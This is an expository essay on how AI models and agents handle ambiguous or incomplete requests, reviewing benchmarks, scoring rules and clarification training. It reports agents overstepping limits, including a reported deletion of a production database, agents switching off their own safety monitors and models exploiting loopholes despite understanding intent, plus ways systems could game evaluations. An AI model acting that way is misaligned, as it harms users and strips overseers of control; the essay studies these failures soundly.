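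Suppose the manager has three applicants and could define "qualified" by productivity, teamwork or leadership.

| Definition | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| Teamwork | Ben | Carla | Ana |
| Leadership | Carla | Ben | Ana |

No applicant is the most qualified under every definition, so the system should show how the order changes. But if the manager can interview two people, Ben should be one of them under any definition. The system can then narrow the decision to Ana or Carla for the other interview without deciding what "qualified" means.

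One objection to covering several readings is that a useful answer often has to choose one. A social media company must either remove a post or leave it up, and three definitions of "hate speech" don't settle which. Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly accept this, but add that picking one meaning is a problem only when it causes one of the harms they describe. That condition doesn't narrow the problem much, since almost any choice hides some alternatives.

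The company can choose, publish and take responsibility for a definition of hate speech, which a model can then apply to each post. If the model instead chooses a definition each time, it sets company policy without anyone's agreement. So the objection justifies a firm decision about each post, but not letting the model choose the definition.

Even a careful definition leaves borderline cases. One remedy in the paper is to have a model judge each post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and send the post to the policy's writers if the verdicts conflict. This is close to filling a gap several times and comparing the results. It can find vague wording, but it won't reveal a rival definition that the writers never considered.

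Other proposed remedies include rewarding models in training for pointing out several meanings, showing interpretations side by side with a short reason for each, and letting people switch between a best guess and the alternatives. An image generator could let users set details such as a person's age instead of filling them in from its training data.

Their argument is mainly conceptual. Their examples show that models do settle the meaning of contested words, but they offer less evidence for the long-term harms, which they describe only as plausible, such as people becoming less able to tolerate ambiguity. Their remedies also leave the model some control over interpretation, because it still selects which meanings to list and in what order. For instance, the table of applicants leaves out experience, and a manager who reads the table may not think to add experience to it.

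### How these answers go wrong

A list of answers grows quickly as a request leaves more details open. If the manager's question also doesn't say whether to include online sales, there are 12 possible answers (3 × 2 × 2). Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may be better than a list when there are more than five readings, and the study with nine analyses suggests that a shorter list is often enough. Suppose 60% of managers mean growth since last year, 30% since last quarter and 10% since the plan began. Answers for the first two periods would then serve 90% of them, and the system could mention the third without giving a figure.

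Some lists include readings the user is unlikely to mean, such as growth since the company's first day of trading. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, it is better to list too many plausible readings than to silently choose a wrong one. That makes sense if the extra readings are plausible, but many of their model's extra answers to clear questions were wrong. Before listing a reading, a system can check whether it can describe someone who would use the request's words to mean it. An investor might ask about growth since the first day of trading, but a manager preparing a quarterly report probably wouldn't.

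A stated assumption is easy to miss if it comes at the end. Suppose a four-page report gives growth as 5% on the first page and explains on the last that all figures compare with the previous quarter. The manager may copy the 5% onto a slide without seeing the explanation. If the first page instead says "Sales grew 5% from last quarter," the assumption is in the same sentence as the figure, and the manager is more likely to copy both.

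A system can also acknowledge the ambiguity without helping to resolve it. "Growth depends on the period you choose" is true, but it leaves the manager to do the calculations, even though the system has the accounts. If the figures for early 2024 are missing, the system should give the other two results and say what data it needs for the third. Similarly, telling the hiring manager that "qualified" means different things to different people doesn't help them sort the applications. They need to see how the order changes under each meaning.

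## Filling gaps in long tasks and before irreversible actions

A manager can choose among three growth figures, but an agent partway through a long task can seldom keep three versions going, because each step needs a definite input. Suppose the agent cleaning up the old report files guesses that "old" means older than two years. It moves the matching files, updates the folder's index and writes "archived reports older than two years" in its log. When it later reads the log to decide what else to clear, the two-year cut-off looks like something the worker asked for, just as a value filled in by single imputation looks like observed data in later analysis.

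### How guesses compound

If a task depends on five independent guesses, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Chance that each guess is right | 5 guesses | 10 guesses | 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that makes five guesses needs each one to be about 98% reliable to have a 90% chance of getting them all right. With twenty guesses, each needs to be about 99.5% reliable.

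In practice, guesses often aren't independent. If the agent has misunderstood what the folder is for, it may get the cut-off, the destination and the file types wrong together. In the extreme case, where five guesses are always all right or all wrong, the chance that all five are right is 90% instead of 59%, but any failure means all five are wrong. The calculation also counts only guesses that affect the result.

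The agent can improve its chances without asking about every guess. Suppose it is 60% sure of one guess and 97% sure of each of four others. The chance that all five are right is 53%. Asking about the weakest guess raises this to 89%, while asking about any one of the others raises it only to 55%.

The later the user corrects the agent or answers its question, the more work the agent has to redo, and a correction can't undo an email the agent has already sent telling colleagues where to find the files.

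### When details arrive one at a time

People often supply details over several messages, which gives a model a chance to correct its early guesses. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems.

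In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. A model that answers once it knows the target and the rate would say three hours, but the correct answer is five because of the melting, which the user may mention last.

Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models when the details came piece by piece. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Scores near the top of each model's range fell by 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages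 was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose complete answers too early, fill them with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on those answers. Longer replies contained more assumptions, which may have made it harder for the models to distinguish the user's requirements from their own additions.

Restating the requirements helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 when it received the details gradually. A final message repeating every requirement raised the score to 76.6, while repeating the earlier requirements in each new message raised it only to 65.3. When GPT-4o received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation, it scored 90.9. This suggests that its early answers kept hurting its performance even after it had all the details.

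Newer models have improved somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on later models and found a 33% drop, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 to 0.224 for three older models.

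To test how much a model's own replies contribute to the problem, they also replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 50.9% of the failures but spoiled 14.7% of the successes. There were more than twice as many successes as failures, so the net gain was only 108 correct answers out of 1,924. The change helped most on tasks that called other software, but it made code worse, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. When something goes wrong, an agent should therefore identify which parts of its earlier work depended on a bad guess instead of discarding all of it.

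*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a different explanation and points out that the simulated users never correct a wrong assumption. A real person who read "three hours" might reply that the snowballs are melting. Laban, however, suspects real conversations could go worse than the simulated ones, because people change their minds. A user who never objects is a realistic assumption for an agent that works unattended, since nobody sees its early guesses.

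Committing early may be more of a habit than a limit on what models can do. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models to withhold answers in early turns, together with training on the final answer, can close most of the gap.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

Agents can fail by leaving a task unfinished or by finishing it in a way the person wouldn't have allowed. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of failure. Its 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and preparing reports. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing.

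For example, one complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal is to produce "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal identifies the file but not what to do with it. Other tasks omit which data source is authoritative or which material the agent must not open.

They tested five models with each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and the information it receives. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A run counted as compliant if it broke none of the constraints in the complete version, and as successful if it also completed the task.

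| Information | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
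| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The 12.5% success rate with a missing goal understates how well the agents did, because nobody answered their questions and a run in which the agent sensibly stopped to ask counted as incomplete. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete version. This raised the success rate with a missing goal to 36.6%. The estimate assumes that the person supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start.

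The same adjustment raised success on tasks with a missing constraint only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents asked in so few of those runs. A missing goal tends to stop the work, which gives the agent a reason to ask, but an agent can keep working without knowing about a constraint. Agents completed the tasks with a missing constraint slightly more often than the fully specified ones.

In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned goals, context or constraints. But in LHAW's office tasks, one model did worse when details were vague than when they were deleted. AM-Bench's ambiguous requests may keep more useful clues than LHAW's vague phrases did.

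An agent's success with complete instructions was a poor guide to how it would handle gaps. With complete information, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the five models, about 84%, but it came fourth across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0%. The harness also affected how often agents asked for clarification. They asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs with NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. A developer who tests a model in one harness therefore can't assume that it will ask as often in another.

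### Can an agent break a rule nobody told it?

One objection to the 4.7% compliance rate is that an agent can't be at fault for breaking a rule it never received. AM-Bench's own example strongly supports this objection. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version with the missing constraint drops the ban and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. Its tool descriptions also no longer mention that the material contains credentials. A careful human assistant might well open the material too, so the 4.7% isn't a fair measure of how readily agents ignore limits.

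The ambiguous version is a better test because the agent knows that a limit exists and has reason to wonder whether it applies. This version tells the agent not to retrieve material that is clearly secret, but describes the validation packet as something used to complete the submission. Compliance was still only 46.6% across the tasks, and agents asked for clarification in 5.8% of runs. The misleading tool description partly excuses agents for opening the packet, but they should still have asked about it.

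Agents complied 98.7% of the time when the rule was explicit, so people who delegate work should state their constraints. But they can't list every limit in advance, and the person whose credentials an agent exposed is harmed whether or not the agent deserves blame. The practical issue is what an agent should do when it doesn't know whether it has permission.

### Unclear targets and high stakes

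Mistakes about permission are especially harmful when an agent works on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at PocketOS in which an agent reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The user had meant it to change only the staging copy, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit.

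The benchmark UnderSpecBench has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, undoing a software release or silencing an alert. Each family has 32 requests, for a total of 2,208. The requests vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. The agents worked without asking for approval of individual actions, and a program compared the system before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

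The paper's abstract gives the overstepping rate as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but its results show that this range counts only the runs in which the agent acted. The rate across all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Agent and model | Acted safely, all runs | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, when it acted | Asked, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
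| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The agents compare differently depending on whether the rate of overstepping is measured across all runs or only those in which the agent acts. When DeepSeek-v4 acts, it oversteps no more often than the best agents, but it acts so often that it oversteps in more runs than any other. The rate for all runs is more useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent unclear requests. Neither rate predicts how often agents overstep in ordinary use, since only one request in 32 was fully specified and these models weren't the strongest available.

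The next table shows the effect of each of the three kinds of variation, with all five agents combined. Each cell compares the clearest requests with the least clear ones, except in the last row, which compares low stakes with high stakes.

| What varied | Agent acted | Safe, when it acted | Wrong object, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
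| Clarity of the action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Stakes | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Unclear targets caused the most damage. When a request referred to something like "the old one" and several objects matched, agents usually picked a plausible one and went ahead. Vague wording about the action caused less harm, since a clearly named target can help an agent work out what the person wants.

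High stakes made almost no difference, although an agent that weighed the possible losses would have acted less often or asked more. The test used only two levels of stakes and signalled them only through the wording, so a stronger warning might have had more effect.

Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent asks questions when the target is unclear because it has something specific to ask, such as which branch to delete. High stakes make a mistake worse but don't show the agent what information is missing. A developer may therefore need a separate rule that makes the agent stop before dangerous actions even when it sees no gap in the request.

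How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 37.6% or less on the other seven kinds of task. Changing a setting that many services share can affect far more than the object named in the request, so the agent has to check both the target and what depends on it.

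### Why silence isn't permission

An agent can reasonably fill in a preference, such as the name of an archive folder, with the most likely option. It should not fill in permission this way, because people often don't mention limits, especially ones they don't expect the agent to reach.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 30% of workers want an unusual folder name, and 80% of those would say so. If a worker says nothing about the name, the chance that they want an unusual one falls from 30% to

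(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8%

Now suppose 30% of folders have a rule against deleting drafts, but only 20% of the workers who use those folders would mention it. Silence lowers the chance that there is a rule from 30% to only

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%

The percentages are invented, but they show why silence can settle a preference and leave a limit almost as likely as before.

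A wrong guess about permission can also harm someone who didn't make the request. If the agent deletes a colleague's only copy of a draft, the worker can't forgive that on the colleague's behalf, as they could forgive a bad folder name. Sometimes the worker has no authority to allow the action, and the agent has to ask someone else.

An agent may also have a reason to prefer the permissive reading, since it makes the task easier to finish. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models the goal of keeping as many objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one object, although in a separate test it always recognised that the user wanted more than one. Other models generally gave more. These are older models and the researchers supplied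 the conflicting goal, but the result shows that a model can understand what a person means and still not act on it.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to send messages on a workplace chat app and switched off security alerts. OpenAI said the agent might have been following its instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

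Requiring explicit permission for everything would make agents useless. A request to clean up a folder plainly allows the agent to list its contents, and probably to move old drafts into an archive. The agent can infer permission for a step if the task clearly needs it, the agent can undo it, and it affects only what the worker controls. Having a tool that can perform an action isn't enough to infer permission. Huang and colleagues likewise advise developers not to let agents treat an available next step as evidence that they may take it.

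| Open point | What the agent can do if the worker hasn't mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Name of the archive folder | Choose one and note the choice |
| Order in which to move the files | Choose whatever is convenient |
| Opening a colleague's private folder to look for duplicates | Leave it closed and ask if the duplicates matter |
| Deleting the drafts permanently | Archive them and ask before deleting |
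| Turning off backups to speed up the work | Leave them on |

### Keeping a list of assumptions

An agent can avoid later treating its guesses as facts by keeping a list of them outside the conversation. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which is another reason to keep the list. For the report files, the list might look like this.

| Open point | Current value | Source | Steps that depend on it |
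|---|---|---|---|
| Which files | Drafts only | Worker's reply | All moves |
| Age cut-off | Two years | Agent's guess, 70% sure | Moving 212 drafts |
| Archive folder | "Archive 2026" | Office guide | Moving 212 drafts, updating the index |
| Permission to delete | Not given | – | None yet |

The source column matters most because it separates what the worker said from what the agent supplied. This distinction also matters when a conversation goes wrong and someone starts a new one. The Decoder reports that Laban's team recommends doing this by having the model summarise all the requests, then starting the new conversation from that summary. If the summary includes "archive files older than two years" without noting that the cut-off was a guess, the new conversation begins with the same mistake and no record of where it came from.

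None of these studies tested such a list. The experiments in which users restated their requirements suggest that it would help but wouldn't fully cancel the effect of earlier mistakes. The list should include only guesses that affect the result, so that it's short enough to check.

The agent should complete as many reversible steps as it can before doing anything permanent. For example, it can list the files, move the drafts and update the index before deleting anything. Moving a file is reversible only if the agent records where it came from and nobody needs it in the meantime. Even an easily reversed change to a live system may interrupt a service for everyone who uses it.

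Before deleting anything, the agent should show the worker a preview of exactly what it would delete. It should write "212 drafts last changed before December 2024" rather than "old drafts", so the worker can see the cut-off it guessed. It should list unusual items first, such as a draft that someone opened last week, because the worker is unlikely to read all 212 names.

**Confirmation of the target and scope.** Suppose deleting the drafts depends on three independent guesses, each 95% likely to be right. The chance that all three are right is 86%, well below the 98% required for deletion in the earlier calculation. The agent should ask something like "Delete these 212 drafts permanently, or leave them in the archive?" If the worker chooses deletion, the agent should delete only the files on the list it showed, because a new search for drafts older than two years could add files the worker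 never saw. The agent needs separate approval to delete drafts from any other folder.

The agent should ask for these confirmations only before permanent or far-reaching steps, so that users don't start approving them out of habit. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, though many of those actions may deserve approval.

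A developer shouldn't rely only on the agent to follow these rules. Ji and colleagues recommend that the surrounding software also require confirmation for irreversible or broad actions, and that the operating system block dangerous ones or hold them for approval. For example, an office could give the agent an account that can move files but can't delete them. If the agent wrongly assumed it had permission to delete a file, it would get an error message and the file would remain.

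**Revisiting earlier guesses.** The agent should check its list again when it gets new information. Suppose the worker mentions halfway through that auditors will need everything from the past three years. The two-year cut-off is now wrong, and the last column shows which moves depended on it. The agent can return the drafts that are between two and three years old, correct the index and leave the rest of its work alone. If it had already deleted those drafts, the list wouldn't help it recover them.

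## Testing and training systems to handle gaps

An agent can note that it was only 70% sure of a cut-off date, but most tests score only whether the date was right. Developers use these tests to choose between models and to guide training, so a model gets no credit for stating its uncertainty.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards false certainty

Suppose 60% of workers who ask an agent to clean up the old report files want the drafts archived and 40% want them deleted. An agent that always guesses archiving is right 60% of the time, the best accuracy available. If it adds that there is a 40% chance the worker wants deletion, its accuracy stays the same, or falls if the grader marks hedged answers as wrong.

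The Brier score instead measures the accuracy of the stated probabilities. It is the sum of the squared differences between each reading's stated probability and its true value, which is 1 for the reading the worker meant and 0 for the other. A lower score is better.

| Stated archive/delete | Loss if the worker meant archive (60%) | Loss if the worker meant delete (40%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
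| 100/0 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 90/10 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| 60/40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the agent states a probability q for archiving, the expected loss is 0.48 + 2(q − 0.6)², which is lowest when q is 0.6. A scoring rule is proper if stating your true beliefs gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, unlike the hit rate, which gives 100/0 and 60/40 the same mark.

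Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet (2025), in *How to rank imputation methods?*, use the energy score, a strictly proper rule for numbers. Written as a loss, it is the average distance between the draws and the true value, minus half the average distance between two draws. In the earlier example, five workers meant "older than" 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 years. The best fixed cut-off has a loss of 1.8, while draws from the five values have a loss of about 1.3. Draws had the worst absolute error, but they have the lower loss here because the energy score rewards the right spread.

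Many tests don't ask for probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing always scores better than admitting doubt or asking for clarification. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of a set of factual questions wrong, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini because GPT-5-mini often declined to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

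Penalizing wrong answers can make asking a clarifying question score better than guessing. Say a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and a clarifying question scores 0. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.6 − 0.4L points on average, so asking is better when L is above 1.5. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and decline to answer when they aren't. When they did this, GPT-5-mini went from scoring below o4-mini to scoring above it.

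### A test plan

A developer could test an agent in five steps:

1. Write each task in complete and incomplete versions, as AM-Bench does. Include a complete version for every reading, to check that the agent can carry each one out, and some versions that omit only a harmless detail.
2. Score three things separately: whether the agent notices the gap, how well it lists and weighs the readings, and what it does.
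3. Charge for needless questions as well as for wrong silent guesses.
4. Run every version many times.
5. Remove information in stages and check that the agent's uncertainty rises.

To see why the third step matters, suppose a test has 50 complete requests and 50 incomplete ones that split 60/40. A wrong guess has a loss of 10 and a question has a loss of 1. The agents make no other mistakes.

| Agent | Accuracy if nobody answers questions | Accuracy if someone answers | Total loss |
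|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 80% | 80% | 200 |
| Always asks | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Asks only when a detail is missing | 50% | 100% | 50 |

If nobody answers the agents' questions during a test, the agent that never asks looks best. If someone does answer, the agent that asks selectively and the one that always asks look the same on accuracy, and only the total loss ranks the selective agent first.

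*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations in this way. A model earns 1 for identifying what the simulated user meant, then loses points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both succeeded in about 79% of conversations, but Llama 4 Scout scored 0.44 to GPT-4.1's 0.66 because it asked almost twice as many questions. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 0.57 with cooperative users, but 0.40 and 0.49 respectively with users who contradicted themselves.

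Each part of the plan has a blind spot and a way for a system to score well without handling gaps well.

| Part of the test | What it misses | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether the agent acts on what it notices | Call every request incomplete |
| Choosing (Brier score) | How bad each mistake would be | Pad the list with far-fetched readings |
| Acting (total loss) | Why the agent failed | Ask short questions that are hard to answer |
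| Repeated runs | Mistakes that every run shares | Give the same output every time |
| Removing information | Kinds of gap that the tester didn't create | Report more doubt whenever a prompt is short |

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) shows why noticing ambiguity needs its own score. The study gave ten models, all now old, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked for an answer, they usually gave one over 95% of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would be right 57.5% of the time on this set, so the test has to report results for clear and ambiguous questions separately.

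An agent can improve its Brier score without making better predictions if it decides how many readings of a request to list and the test averages over them. Suppose it honestly assigns 60% and 40% to two readings, for an expected average of 0.24. Adding eight absurd readings at 0% improves the average to 0.048. Summing the squared errors instead of averaging them removes this advantage.

Testers should count only explicit requests for information or permission as questions. Huang and colleagues, for example, exclude an agent's checks of its own work. *CLAIM* (2026) separately scores whether a question was needed and whether it concerned the right detail. The second score covers only requests where the model chose to ask, so a model could raise it by asking only in easy cases. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) compares the model's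 final version of the request with what the person meant, which can catch a model that asks a good question but misuses the reply.

If an agent wrongly deletes files in 2% of runs, there is an 82% chance that ten runs will all look safe. More runs help testers catch rare mistakes but not constant ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that consistent errors can escape checks that rely on agreement between answers. The tester therefore has to compare the answers with a known intention.

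Van Buuren found that as he removed context, response entropy tracked accuracy far better than top-answer frequency did. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) instead adds hints, then checks whether confidence rises and whether it matches accuracy at each level of information. The second check matters because an agent's confidence could rise from 95% to 99%, passing the first check, while only half its answers are right.

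If an agent's probabilities are correct, removing a fact from a request must raise its uncertainty on average, but not in every case. For example, an agent that is 90% sure it should archive the drafts may drop to 50% when it learns that they contain personal data. Removing that fact would make it more confident.

Removing a detail from a request also changes the request's length and the context around the remaining text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reported higher confidence in the same reasoning when other context surrounded it. A tester can control for this by replacing the removed detail with neutral text of the same length. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) instead keeps a medical case the same and adds only wording that signals uncertainty. If a model's confidence changes as much in that test as it does when facts are missing, the model may be reacting to the wording.

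### Rewarding useful questions

Training can reward some of the same things. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models with CIGAsk, a method that uses separate rewards for when a model asks and what it asks. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, got no new information and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the correct figure.

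GPT-4o simulates the user during training. It has access to the user's intended meaning but is instructed not to reveal any figures and to push back on vague questions. The model being trained can ask up to three questions before it answers, and its reward has three parts.

The first is for the final answer, based on how closely its words match the correct one. The second, counterfactual information gain, values what each question brought in:

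gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

A copy of the model that doesn't change during training supplies both probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is ln 3, or 1.10. If the user only repeats the original question and the probability stays at 20%, the gain is 0. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3, so the question that raised the probability to 60% earns 0.33.

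The third part depends on whether the request was ambiguous, according to labels in the data.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model earns nothing for not asking about a clear request, which encourages it to ask. Before the training algorithm rescales the rewards, this part of the reward, taken alone, favours asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third. If not asking about a clear request also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half.

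Li and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 questions about financial tables and texts, then retrained it without parts of the method. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Training | F1, all questions | F1, after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
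| No reward for information | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No reward for timing | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Changing model measures the gain | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The timing reward accounts for most of the increase in asking. Without it, about twice as many of the model's questions failed, often because the model asked something and then answered it itself. The information reward improved the answers that followed a question. When the model in training measured its own gain instead of a frozen copy doing so, the measure changed as the model did, and the results were much worse (last row). Before this training, when a prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 41% of clear questions and only 33% of ambiguous ones.

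The full method still asks for clarification too often. About 16% of the questions in this data set are ambiguous, so at these rates the model would ask for clarification on roughly 270 ambiguous questions and 430 clear ones. The problem may depend on the underlying model. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones.

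Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Changing the size of the timing reward from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 reduced F1 to about 0.70, a larger drop than removing either reward caused. This might be because 0.3 really is the best size, or it might be partly due to chance.

Results also depend on the model that simulates the user. F1 was 0.783 with a 7-billion-parameter model but 0.677 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's reply matched the user's intention in only one of eight conversations checked, so good questions often brought little or no benefit.

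Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 9.4% of the questions in one set, NQ Open, which they take as a sign of restraint. But Su and Cardie cite earlier work that found several plausible answers for more than half of the questions in the collection NQ Open comes from, so the model may have missed many ambiguous questions.

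### Training for several answers with confidences

A model can also learn to report its alternatives without asking the user anything. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus a form of the Brier score (the average squared error of the confidences).

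They compared it with a model that had learned to give one answer and a confidence, which they ran three times per question.

| Task | Correct answers per set, single → several | First answer correct, single → several |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses from symptoms | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% |
| Questions with supporting text removed | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% |
| Short programs | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% |

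The new model covered more of the possible diagnoses, but its first diagnosis was right less often. That trade-off is reasonable for a doctor choosing which tests to order but poor for software that acts on the first answer. For diagnoses and programs, the new model also used less than half as much text as three separate runs.

For programs, some of the variety is superficial, because two programs count as different if their code has a different structure. In the paper's example, two of the three solutions work the same way, since they both convert the two numbers to text and compare the lengths.

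The model's confidences were accurate for diagnoses but not for questions with missing text. On those questions, the gap between its confidence in its first answer and its accuracy averaged 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. In an example about a patient with a cough, it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which left nothing for any other illness. An agent choosing among interpretations of a request needs to keep some probability for "something else", which this training didn't teach the model to do.

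### How training narrows correct answers

Many developers now train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that this training favours one of two equally correct answers, even though in theory both earn the same reward.

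Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task with several correct solutions, including colouring graphs, writing Python code and planning with limited ingredients. A program checks whether an answer is correct and also identifies which solution it is. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers are different solutions:

variety = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. A 60/40 split gives 0.48, and a 92/8 split gives 0.15.

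The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each kind of task with three versions of the method. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, while accuracy generally stayed the same or improved. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. Afterwards, it did so for as few as 22.

They explain this as a feedback loop. The model learns from its own sampled answers, so a solution that starts out slightly more common receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. A solution that stops appearing receives none. This drift comes from learning on a limited number of samples, so the earlier formula for perfect training doesn't capture it.

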